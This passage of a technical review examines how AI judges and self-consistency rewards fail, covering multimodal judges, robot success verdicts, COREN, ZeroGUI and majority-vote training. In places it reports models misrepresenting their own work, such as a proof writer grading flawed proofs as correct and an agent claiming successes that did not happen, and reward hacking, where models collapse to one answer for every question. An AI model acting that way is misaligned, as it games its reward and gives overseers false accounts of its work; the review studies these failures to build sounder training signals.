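The proof writer needed similar training before it could judge its own work. When asked to write a proof and grade it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. With a worthless proof, the writer received 0.24 if it described the faults accurately and nothing if it claimed full marks.

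### Misreading a picture, or ignoring it

Judges that assess images and videos can misperceive what is there, or perceive it correctly but fail to use it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these errors by altering correct descriptions of images. They changed a colour, a number or a spatial relation but kept the reasoning equally plausible. For instance, a mug to the left of a laptop might become a mug to its right. The judge should score the original description higher.

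Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, failed to prefer the accurate description of an image in 30.5% of comparisons. Park and colleagues also asked it directly about the image. In 14.0% of all comparisons, it got both the question and the ranking wrong, so it had probably misread the image. In another 16.4%, more than half of its errors, it answered the question correctly but still didn't prefer the accurate description, so it could identify the relevant detail but didn't use it in its verdict.

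The judges' accuracy was above 80% when the altered description also contained bad reasoning, but more than ten points lower when the picture was the only clue. A test in which bad answers are wrong in several ways can therefore make a judge look more observant than it is. Park and colleagues trained a similar judge to rank accurate descriptions above altered ones, and altered ones above those that also reasoned badly. This reduced its error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%, though in about half of the remaining errors it still answered the direct question correctly.

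Unlike Chen and colleagues, Park and colleagues relied on automatic checks to confirm that each edit had made the description wrong. Relying on these checks is less worrying when an edit changes a colour or a number than when it overstates a scientific claim, because people rarely disagree about details such as how many mugs are on a table.

### A drawer that is both open and closed

In robotics, developers use such judges to decide whether an attempt at a task succeeded. The verdict can serve as a reward or determine which recordings go into the training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the instruction and the recording, and answered whether the robot had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so a model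 that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact, where a peg might stop just short of its hole. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.4 points, so part of the difficulty was finding where to look.

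Most earlier tests of this kind used artificial failures. A common method pairs a recording of a success with a different instruction, which should change the verdict. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a model can learn to recognise how such failures were made, and three quarters of the failures in their own set happened naturally. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. This is consistent with the training having taught them the quirks of particular datasets, but doesn't prove it.

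An example in *RoboReward* (2026) shows how a contradiction can reveal an error. A robot is told to pull a drawer out. It fails to grasp the handle and the drawer stays closed, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gives the attempt 5 out of 5. Someone who saw only the instruction and the score would have no reason to doubt the score.

Now suppose the developer submits the same recording with the instruction to leave the drawer closed, and the model again gives 5 out of 5. This verdict is also plausible, and it is correct. But the first verdict implies that the drawer ended up open and the second that it ended up closed, so the developer can tell without watching the video that at least one is wrong. The second verdict is hypothetical, but Park and colleagues' results make it easy to imagine, since their judges often read an image correctly and then ignored it.

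The contradiction doesn't show which verdict is wrong. The developer could discard both, or ask a narrower question, such as whether there is a gap between the drawer and the cabinet. Lee and colleagues' method for household robots uses questions of this type, with known answers, to filter rewards.

Without such a check, the error could harm training. In another attempt described in *RoboReward*, the robot opened the drawer, but the same model gave it only 2 out of 5. If GRPO compared just these two attempts, the mean reward would be 3.5 and the standard deviation 1.5. The failed attempt would get an advantage of +1 and the successful one −1, so the update would make failure more likely.

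### Which failures repeated sampling would catch

Asking the same question again would reveal few of these errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Scout's agreement with its own earlier grades was 0.97, but it changed its verdict after only 9.3% of relevant edits. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with itself was 0.41, and it changed its verdict after 56.1% of relevant edits. Noise can't explain most of those changes, because it would also affect verdicts after irrelevant edits, and Haiku changed its verdict after only 8.3% of those. A developer who chose the more repeatable of the two judges would therefore have picked the one that responded to fewer relevant edits.

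Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements is also an unreliable defence against near-empty answers. If a judge has a 90% chance of accepting "Thought process:" on a given question, the majority of five independent votes will accept it 99% of the time. Zhao and colleagues combined five votes with step-by-step reasoning. The average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. They changed both things at once, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from voting.

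Grading the same proof repeatedly can help detect invented faults, but only if someone compares the reported faults as well as the scores. A grader that reports a division by zero in one run and a missing case in the next may give 0.5 both times. If it invents the same fault every time, repetition makes the fault look more credible, so the proof needs a separate check.

A second view of the scene is more useful for detecting a judge's spatial errors than a second sample of its answer about the same view. Suppose two cameras face each other across a table. If the front camera shows a cup to the left of a plate, the rear camera will show it to the right. If a judge answers "left" for both views, its answers contradict each other, even if it repeats them every time it is sampled.

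But a judge that always confuses left and right would pass this test, because it would answer "right" for the front view and "left" for the rear one. Its answer would also change whenever the cup moved to the other side of the plate, and stay the same when the tablecloth changed. It would show perfect invariance and perfect sensitivity while getting every answer wrong. A single picture with a gold label would reveal the error.

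## Training experiments that filter judgements by consistency

A filter that removes many wrong verdicts can still produce a poor training signal if it also removes too many right ones. The only way to find out is to train a policy on the verdicts that remain. Lee and colleagues did this in 2024 with COREN, their method for household robots, which applies contextual, structural and temporal consistency to the same rewards. Its judges are now old, so the results are a better guide to the filters than to current models.

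### Learning chores from recordings

The agent acts in VirtualHome, a simulated house with four rooms, and chooses among 58 actions such as "find fridge" or "grab apple". Lee and colleagues took one expert recording for each of 25 tasks and inserted random actions to create failed attempts, which gave them about 8,000 recordings. Some had a label, 1 for success or 0 for failure. The agent, a small network with 117 million parameters, was trained by offline reinforcement learning, which means it learned only from these recordings and never acted in the house during training.

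One label at the end of a long recording gives little guidance. If an agent picks up the salmon, opens the fridge and then sits on the sofa, a final label of 0 doesn't show that the first two actions were useful. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro therefore judged every action on a scale from −2 to 2. The action that should come next scored 2, and an impossible one, such as picking up something out of view, scored −2. The judge received the instruction, the names of the visible objects and the earlier actions, but no plan of the house. It had to guess where things such as the flowerpot were, and a wrong guess would reward the agent for walking to the wrong room.

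The test used five detailed and five short instructions per task. A detailed one might tell the agent to find the salmon in the microwave, carry it to the fridge, open the door, put it in and close the door. The short version only asks it to store the salmon in the fridge. Detailed instructions often reveal the location that the judge doesn't know, so the short ones are a better test of the problem COREN is meant to solve. The agent had not seen any of the wordings before, but it had trained on all 25 tasks.

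### From five scores to one reward

The judge scores each action under five prompts. Let R_n be the score under prompt n. The contextual filter takes the most frequent score:

r_C = the value r that maximises Σ 1[R_n = r]

The sum runs over the prompts, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The other two filters take the same vote after dropping some of the scores:

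r_S: drop R_n if prompt n gives a wrong answer to a question about the scene

r_T: drop R_n if the action belongs to H_n and the judge rejects H_n as a plan

H_n is the plan made up of the highest-scoring action at each step under prompt n. In the backward check, the judge decides whether this plan is good. A failed check removes only those top scores, so the low scores given to other actions under the same prompt still count.

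In an example from the appendix, the instruction is to enjoy a fruit snack on the couch. The agent has done nothing yet, the only visible object is a picture frame, and the action is "grab apple". Under the scoring rules, this action should earn −2 because the apple is out of view.

| Prompt | Score | Scene question | Backward check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Failed | Passed |
| 2 | 1 | Failed | Failed |
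| 3 | −2 | Failed | Passed |
| 4 | −2 | Passed | Passed |
| 5 | 2 | Failed | Passed |

The contextual vote is a tie between 2 and −2. The backward check removes the 1, but the tie remains. Only the scene question breaks the tie, by leaving −2 as the single remaining score.

However, Lee and colleagues print 2 as the scene filter's result here, although no surviving prompt gave that score. The appendix has three such examples, each with three filtered rewards. Four of the nine rewards contradict the votes shown beside them, and another four come from ties. The contradictions may be typing errors that never affected the experiments, but the examples are useful only for illustrating the procedure. They also show how easily five votes can tie when spread over five possible scores.

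COREN then combines the three rewards:

reward = w_C r_C + w_S r_S + w_T r_T

A second network chooses the weights for each action. They are positive and add up to one. With filtered rewards of −2, −2 and 2 and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined reward is −1.2. Training adjusts this network to minimise

(discounted sum of rewards in the recording − α × success label)²

where α is a constant that sets the scale, and discounting makes later rewards count slightly less. If the backward check tends to give high rewards in recordings that failed, its weight should fall.

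The combined reward is a weighted average, so it can't lie outside the range of the three filtered rewards, and the weights affect it only where those rewards differ. If all five prompts favour the balcony and pass both checks, the three filtered rewards are all 2, and so is the combined reward, whatever the weights. The failure labels on recordings that went to the balcony are evidence that this reward is wrong, but the network can't use them to correct the reward for that action.

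### Which parts helped

The next table gives the share of instructions that the trained agents completed.

| Training signal | Detailed instructions | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Success and failure labels only | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| One prompt, vote over three samples | 43.2% | 40.8% |
| Vote across five prompts | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Scene questions, then vote | 52.0% | 45.6% |
| Backward check, then vote | 45.6% | 41.6% |
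| All three rewards, averaged | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| All three rewards, majority vote | 60.8% | 55.2% |
| All three rewards, learned weights | 66.4% | 57.6% |

The full method beat voting on a single prompt by 23 points on detailed instructions and 17 on short ones. Each score is based on 125 instructions, so its margin of error is about eight points either way, and probably more because the instructions come in groups of five per task. The overall gain is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

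Of the three filters, the backward check has the weakest support. On its own, it did slightly worse than the plain vote across prompts. Adding it to the other two filters raised success on detailed instructions from 64.8% to 66.4%, a difference of two instructions out of 125. The gain on short instructions was larger, from 52.0% to 57.6%.

More prompts helped too. The full method reached 36.8% with one prompt, 50.4% with three, 66.4% with five and 69.6% with seven.

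The filters and learned weights did not make up for a weak judge. With Llama 3 8B in place of Gemini, they produced an agent that completed 12.0% of the detailed instructions, not far above the 5.6% from labels alone. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the agent did as well as with Gemini on detailed instructions (65.6%) but much worse on short ones (40.8%). When Lee and colleagues gave a judge images of the scene instead of object names, average success over both types of instruction fell from 62.0% to 26.0%, which fits the errors that visual judges make in other tests.

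The gain also appeared in a second simulator, ALFRED, where the agent must navigate between rooms to reach an object. COREN completed 72.0% of detailed instructions there, against 46.4% for the best of the other reward methods. The results did not include a method that simply imitated the successful recording of each task, which would have been a natural comparison because the test reused the training tasks.

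### How much of this is consistency?

COREN used information from outside the judge, namely gold success labels and the answers supplied with the scene questions. If these were responsible for most of its results, the experiment would show little about consistency.

In the table, the majority vote over the three rewards, which doesn't use the success labels, reached 60.8%. This accounts for about three quarters of COREN's gain over single-prompt voting on detailed instructions, and a slightly larger share on short ones. So most of the improvement came without the labels. The comparison isn't clean, because COREN also used more prompts and more calls to the judge than the method it beat.

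The scene answers used as ground truth aren't fully reliable. GPT-4 wrote all 139 of them by naming the visible objects that matter for a task, and one sample answer lists a desk and a cat, although the cat isn't among the visible objects. For each scene, COREN picks the question from the most similar scene in this set and accepts any answer whose meaning is close enough to GPT-4's. The structural filter is therefore closer to a comparison with a second, stronger model than to a check against what is actually in the house.

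The success labels matter more when objects move. Lee and colleagues put items such as the cereal and the cat in new places, relabelled recordings as successes or failures under the new layout, and refitted the weights without collecting new scores from the judge. On the eight tasks where this was possible, COREN completed 60.0% of detailed instructions and 45.0% of short ones. Single-prompt voting completed 35.4% and 31.3%, but its agent received no information about the new layout, so the new labels may account for much of the difference.

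The study doesn't report how accurate the rewards were, even in the appendix. The agents improved, so the filters probably removed more bad scores than good ones, but the tables don't show how many of each they removed. The simulator could have been used to check the scores for many actions, since the expert recordings show which action should come next.

### Unanimous verdicts for a computer-use agent

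In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) measured both the accuracy of the rewards and the agent's success. The agent views screenshots of a computer and operates it by clicking and typing. One model invents practice tasks, and a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, decides from the screenshots whether each attempt succeeded. The judge answers four times, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 only if all four answers are "success".

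Yang and colleagues checked the rewards against human labels for a random set of attempts. Precision is the share of rewarded attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that received a reward. The last column gives an agent's success rate on tasks from three applications after training on each type of reward.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
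| One verdict | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| One verdict, judge also reads the agent's comments | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

For every 100 real successes in the sample, a single verdict rewarded 62 successes and 53 failures. Requiring unanimity reduced these numbers to 51 and 32, a drop of 17% in right rewards and 40% in wrong ones, and the agent did a little better. Yang and colleagues conclude that rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes. The second row fits this conclusion. The agent's comments sometimes claim a success that didn't happen, and a judge that read them rewarded many more failures.

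The effect is modest. If the four verdicts had been independent, and every success had the same 61.7% chance of approval each time, about 14% of successes would have passed all four. In fact 51% did, so the judge mostly gave the same verdict each time. Even when reward required unanimous approval, 38.5% of the rewarded attempts were failures. The agent improved by 1.6 points, and success rates on the full benchmark varied by about a point between runs of the same agent.

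On the full OSWorld benchmark of 369 computer tasks, training raised the success rate of the stronger of two agents from 17.7% to 20.2%. Training on invented tasks alone raised it only to 18.2%. The rest of the gain came after the agent also trained on the test tasks, with rewards from the judge and no gold labels.

Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the agent should report failure on them. Training raised the agent's success on the possible tasks from 11.3% to 15.8%. This gain is larger than the overall one, so success on the impossible tasks must have fallen. The calculated drop is from about 90% to about 70%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the judge lacks detailed knowledge of the software and that wrongly rewarded attempts made the agent overconfident.

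### Giving split votes less weight

A unanimity rule reduces four verdicts to a yes or a no, so it treats a 3–1 vote the same as a 0–4 vote. A less strict option is to reduce the reward as the judge's answers diverge. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* on simple simulated tasks, such as finding the keys to locked doors on a grid. The judge compares two consecutive states and decides whether the later one is closer to the goal. A scoring model then learns to give each state a number.

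Suppose the judge prefers the later state in a share c of its answers, and let d be the later state's score minus the earlier one's. Training minimises

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p), with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the loss for soft labels from *Constitutional AI*, with a share of repeated answers in place of the judge's own probability. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when d = log(c / (1 − c)). Lin and colleagues use d itself as the reward for moving from one state to the next. If eight answers out of ten favour the later state, the reward is 1.39. With six it is 0.41, and with five it is zero, so evenly split answers don't push the agent in either direction.

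The same formula gives −1.39 when eight answers out of ten favour the wrong state, so a confident error still produces a large misleading reward. The method protects against a judge whose answers are inconsistent, and the paper's proof covers only this case.

Lin and colleagues do report accuracy. On three grid tasks, Mixtral ranked 60% to 76% of pairs correctly with one query per pair. The scoring model trained on those rankings got 66% to 89% right, presumably because it learned from many similar pairs and some of the errors cancelled out. But on one of the tasks, Llama 3 8B ranked 54% of pairs correctly, and the scoring model trained on its rankings got 55% right.

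In the most striking result, an agent trained on artificial rankings that were only 60% accurate, with ten queries per pair, learned to perform almost as well as possible on the hardest grid task. A majority of ten independent votes at 60% accuracy would be right 73% of the time if a coin toss settled ties, and the scoring model also combines rankings from many pairs. However, Lin and colleagues created these labels by adding random errors to correct rankings separately for each simulated query. This made the errors independent, which errors in repeated calls to a real model usually are not.

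Real queries to Mixtral gave a weaker but positive result. In all four tasks tested, agents learned faster and earned more with five queries per pair than with one, so some of Mixtral's errors must have varied between calls. However, in a task where a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, the weaker judges seemed to rank going faster above simply moving forward. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the way the prompt compared speeds, and more answers to the same prompt would probably repeat the mistake.

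### Choosing the verdict that agrees with the others

Researchers can also use agreement between judgements to train the judge itself. In *Judge as A Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for a judge that evaluates systems that look up documents before answering a question. The judge sees several answers and a reference answer, and picks the best and the worst. It does this eight times, each time with a different combination of four criteria: invented facts, completeness, coherence, and agreement in meaning with the reference.

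Each verdict includes written reasoning. A separate model turns the full text of verdict i into a vector v_i, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method calculates the verdict's average similarity to all k verdicts:

S_i = (1/k) Σ cos(v_i, v_j)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The verdict with the highest S_i becomes the preferred example and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation then trains the judge on this pair. The score reflects the whole text of each verdict, so two verdicts could count as similar because their reasoning uses similar words, even if their chosen answers differ.

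Liu and colleagues tested the trained judges by having them choose among sampled answers to questions from three datasets. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct.

| Judge | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts selected by agreement | 52.3% | 53.6% |
| Trained on randomly selected verdicts | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Selected by agreement, no reference answer at test time | 41.1% | 46.6% |

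Selecting by agreement added 1.9 points for one judge and 0.3 for the other, while removing the reference answer subtracted 11.3 and 7.1 points. The judges had learned to work with a reference answer, so removing it may exaggerate its importance, but it clearly mattered far more than agreement among verdicts.

The judges then supplied preferences for training question-answering systems. When Llama 3 8B was both judge and answering system, the average score on six datasets was 63.6 using preferences from the untrained judge and 65.7 using those from the trained one. For a smaller answering system, the gain was 0.2 or 0.8 points, depending on the judge.

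Training also made the verdicts more alike. For Qwen, the average similarity across criteria on one dataset rose from 0.83 to 0.93. The training selected for similarity, so this increase doesn't show that the verdicts improved.

An example that Liu and colleagues count as a success shows the danger. A question asks for the virulence factors of anthrax, but the reference answer only names the bacterium, which doesn't answer the question. The untrained judge chose an answer that listed actual factors. The trained judge preferred one that mentioned the bacterium and described the factors only as a group of proteins. That choice agreed better with the reference.

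### Measuring a robot's progress from both ends

Robotics researchers have developed COREN's backward check furthest. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress on a task, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. The model compares camera images of two moments, so it can estimate the same progress in three ways: by adding up small changes from step to step, by measuring forward from the start, and by measuring backward from an image of the goal. The basic method averages the three estimates.

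An optional version uses disagreement as a warning. Let F be the forward estimate, B the backward one and M their mean. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight on a new estimate is

w = exp(−α (|B − F| / M)²)

where α controls how strict the check is. With α = 1, estimates of 0.6 and 0.6 give a weight of 1. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 give a weight of 0.24, so the recorded progress hardly moves. The reasoning is that the two estimates tend to diverge in situations unlike the training data. But if the model misreads the scene in the same way from both ends and returns 0.8 twice, the weight is 1 again.

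On three tasks with a real robot, agents trained on the average of the three estimates succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% to 70.0% for agents trained on only one estimate. This gain of 15 to 22.5 points is far larger than the roughly two points or less that agreement added in the experiments by Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. The difference may arise because the three estimates start from different images and so contain different information. The result supports averaging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the disagreement weight.

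Outside information was about as important. The model normally learns from one human demonstration before training on a new task. Without that demonstration, success fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, and Tan and colleagues observed the model rewarding some bad actions and penalising some good ones.

The way the agent receives the reward made the largest difference. A simple choice is the change in progress, new minus old, much like the score difference that Lin and colleagues use. An agent that reaches 0.8 and stops there then keeps everything it has earned, and may avoid a risky final step. Tan and colleagues multiply the new progress by a discount factor γ and add a reward of 1 for finishing:

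reward = finish + γ × new progress − old progress

With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at a progress estimate of 0.8 loses 0.008 of reward per step. Without this change, the success rate dropped to 41.3% because agents stayed in states that were good enough. So a training signal can fail even when the progress estimates stay the same.

The formula guarantees that the best policy under the full reward is also the best policy under the finishing reward alone. But in these experiments the same model gives the finishing reward whenever its estimate of progress reaches 0.95. If the model puts a failed attempt at 0.96, that attempt earns the finishing reward, and the formula does not correct the error.

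The full method had a 95.2% success rate on eight real tasks, compared with 68.0% for agents rewarded only at the end. In simulation, its final success rate was only slightly higher, at 81.0% compared with 79.9%, but it got close to that level after 395 attempts instead of 560.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) suggests that two images and a consistency check weren't enough, because comparing before and after misses what happened in between and what a failure looks like. It adds reference images or the history of the attempt. With these additions, a score for how well estimated progress follows the true order of events rose from 0.906 to 0.958 in unfamiliar situations. The score measures only order, so the estimates could still all be too high.

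*RARM* (2026) also uses a confidence check, and applies it to progress through one successful demonstration. The model judges how far through the demonstration the robot is, and the robot earns a reward only for forward progress that the model is confident about. Removing the confidence condition made the results worse, which supports the finding in *ZeroGUI* that withholding doubtful rewards helps. The approach depends on the demonstration being representative of the task.

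*DenseReward* (2026) relies on training with artificially created failures rather than on agreement. Its progress estimates were off by 0.081 on average, compared with about 0.29 for two general Qwen3-VL models, and it beat earlier reward models for robots. Such results need testing on other recordings, because five specialised failure detectors in *FailBench* did worse than the general models they came from.

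The most direct way to test a model's judgements as a training signal is to replace them with a person's and compare the results. In real-robot training, rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model in *RoboReward* produced better policies than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from people worked best.

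## Training on a model's own majority vote

A developer without people or a trusted judge to grade answers can still reward a model for giving answers that match its own majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), Zuo and colleagues train a model this way on a benchmark's questions without using the answer key, then score it on the same questions against that key.

### One question, eight answers

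Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. One training step then works like this:

1. A script extracts the final answer from each solution and ignores the reasoning. The answers are 12, 15, 12, 9, 12, 15, 7 and 20.
2. The script counts them. With three votes, 12 is the most frequent answer, so it becomes the label.
3. Each solution that ends in 12 earns a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0.
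4. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so GRPO gives the three winning solutions an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. The update makes 12 more likely, and the model votes again the next time the question comes up.

In the real experiments, the model wrote 64 solutions for the vote and trained on 32 of them.

If the majority answer, 12, is correct, all eight rewards are right. If the correct answer is 31, which no solution reached, the label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are still right because the five solutions with other answers are also wrong and get no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition problems, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

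The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The model solved about 13% of these problems, so a rule that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The harm from wrong rewards depends on their combined effect on the gradient, which a count of right and wrong rewards doesn't measure.

### What the model could already do

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, before and after training on its questions.

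| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 42.3% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 40.8% | 51.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as much as it did with gold labels for the same questions. After training, its single answers were also more accurate than its original majority vote. Giving its original majority answers more consistently could not have raised its accuracy above that vote's, so some majorities must have changed from wrong to right during training.

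The gains were largest on easy problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method relies on knowledge the model already has.

The starting figures support this. Before training, the model did worse on the easiest level than on the middle one, where it scored 36.3%. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut the average to 624. Failing easy problems more often than harder ones probably means the model had trouble finishing its answers, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

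### The same answer to every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on three larger training sets and tested the model on separate competition problems. With each set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its accuracy at its best point. With two of the sets, its accuracy matched that of training on gold labels. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy kept pace with gold-label training at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell substantially, while gold-label training continued to produce slow gains.

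The training reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer for every question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning remained correct but its final answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. All its samples agreed, so each one earned the full reward.

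Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately would not lead it to answer 0 to both, because 0 is unlikely to have been the most common answer to both at the start. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so it can learn to answer 0 to all of them, which makes 0 the majority answer every time. Giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, and so does answering every question correctly.

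### Five rewards and three ways to fail

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. On three competition benchmarks, training on the majority vote at first matched or slightly beat training on gold labels, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

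They also tested four rewards that measure the model's confidence in a solution without comparing answers. Let p₁ to p_T be the probabilities that the model gave to the T tokens it wrote. Two of the rewards are

probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Another measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens, averaged over the solution. The last, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely.

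The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Shrinking answers.** The probability reward falls with every extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens earn 0.35 and a hundred earn 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little.
- **Repetition.** An average removes that penalty but rewards padding. If a solution has 100 tokens at 0.9 and the model adds 900 repeated ones at 0.999, the typical probability per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Both rewards based on averages of this sort led to repetitive text.
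- **Slow decline.** Voting and self-certainty lasted longest, and neither collapsed in the first pass through the data. A vote counts only the final answer, so neither brevity nor padding earns anything directly.

### Training on one question at a time

To see what happens to individual questions, He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct in only 3 cases, with two answers becoming right and one becoming wrong. In the other 22, the model only grew more certain of an answer that was already right or wrong.

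Training on one question can still affect others. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong and trained the model on each alone. Its answers to two other test problems went from wrong to right. They treat this as generalisation, but the answers to the same two problems had also become right in the first experiment. The model may have been so close to answering them correctly that almost any training would have changed its answers.

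A larger experiment used 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. After the first 100 steps, none of the labels were correct, but accuracy on two separate benchmarks still rose. There were too few correct labels to have caused the improvement.

### Why small datasets are safer

Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more consistently ended in collapse. The model saw each problem 600 times when there were 32 and about once when there were 16,384, so seeing the same questions too often can't be the cause of the collapse.

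Shafayat and colleagues suggest an explanation. A question stops changing the model once all its sampled answers agree. With 30 questions, this happens quickly and training effectively stops. With thousands, new questions with split votes keep pushing the model towards agreement, which is easiest to reach by giving the same answer to every question. Measurements by He and colleagues fit this explanation. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.057, about half of what 512 problems produced. The benchmarks used for TTRL have between 30 and 500 questions, which may be why its first results looked stable.

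### Using collapse as a forecast

Some models last much longer than others when trained on their own majority vote. He et al. propose using this duration as a quick test of whether a model is worth training on gold labels. They train the model on its own votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that gold labels would give. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that reached this step later also gained more from training on gold labels. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full gold-label training.

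He and colleagues say the test needs no gold labels, but they define the collapse step by comparing rewards with gold labels. A developer without gold labels would have to watch for another sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in the voting reward. The seven collapse steps in the fast version of the test form two clusters, from 14 to 22 and from 112 to 195, so the correlation may show little more than a difference between two groups of models.

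### Repairs that keep the vote

The simplest fix is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so gold labels for 1% of the training problems were enough to find a good stopping point.

Another way to prevent collapse is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and never update them. A model that answered 0 to everything would then earn little reward, because its answers would match few of the stored labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. Training only on the third of questions with the highest vote shares also prevented collapse for three passes through the data.

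Co-Reward adds a test of contextual consistency. The model answers both the original question and a rewording, and in the formula that He and colleagues give, an answer earns a point for each majority it matches:

reward = 1[matches the majority on the original] + 1[matches the majority on the rewording]

An answer that is popular under only one wording scores 1 out of 2. But a model that answers 0 to both versions scores 2, so the formula alone doesn't remove the incentive to collapse.

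Other repairs are meant to protect correct answers that lose the vote. SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and separately marks some answers as wrong. In the example with eight solutions, three votes would presumably be too few for a reward, so training would not favour 12 over a possibly correct 15. TTRL-Guard reduces the reward on questions where the vote doesn't stay stable during training.

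Gkountouras and colleagues compared these methods with their own, CANON, by training Qwen3-4B on 83 competition problems without answers.

| Training signal | Accuracy on the same problems | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 0 |
| TTRL | 70.3% | 8.1 |
| TTRL-Guard | 70.5% | 9.4 |
| SCRL | 71.0% | 9.8 |
| CANON | 76.5% | 1.2 |
| Gold labels, 60 steps | 71.7% | 6.4 |
| Gold labels, 180 steps | 79.6% | 19.2 |

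The two guards raised TTRL's score by less than a point. But collapse was unlikely anyway with a set as small as 83 problems, so the comparison doesn't show how well the guards would prevent it on a larger set.

CANON uses the majority vote to choose a reference solution. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the method picks the one with the highest confidence among those that reach the majority answer. A frozen copy of the model takes the question and this reference as input, then computes the probability of each possible next token at every position in all 32 solutions. Training moves the model's predictions, made without the reference, towards those of the copy. The model therefore gets a target at every token, rather than a single reward for each solution.

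Most of the gain comes from having the copy read a solution to the same problem. When the copy read a placeholder with no content, accuracy was 66.6%, hardly above the start. It was 69.5% with only the majority answer and 69.9% with a solution to a different problem. A solution checked against gold labels gave 76.9%, almost the same as CANON's 76.5%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, where the checked solution gave 62.5% and CANON 54.6%.

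With CANON, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was correct but had less than half the votes, and by 4.3 points where it was correct and had more than half. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points where the majority was confidently wrong, but this was the case for only 41 of the 1,493 results for individual questions.

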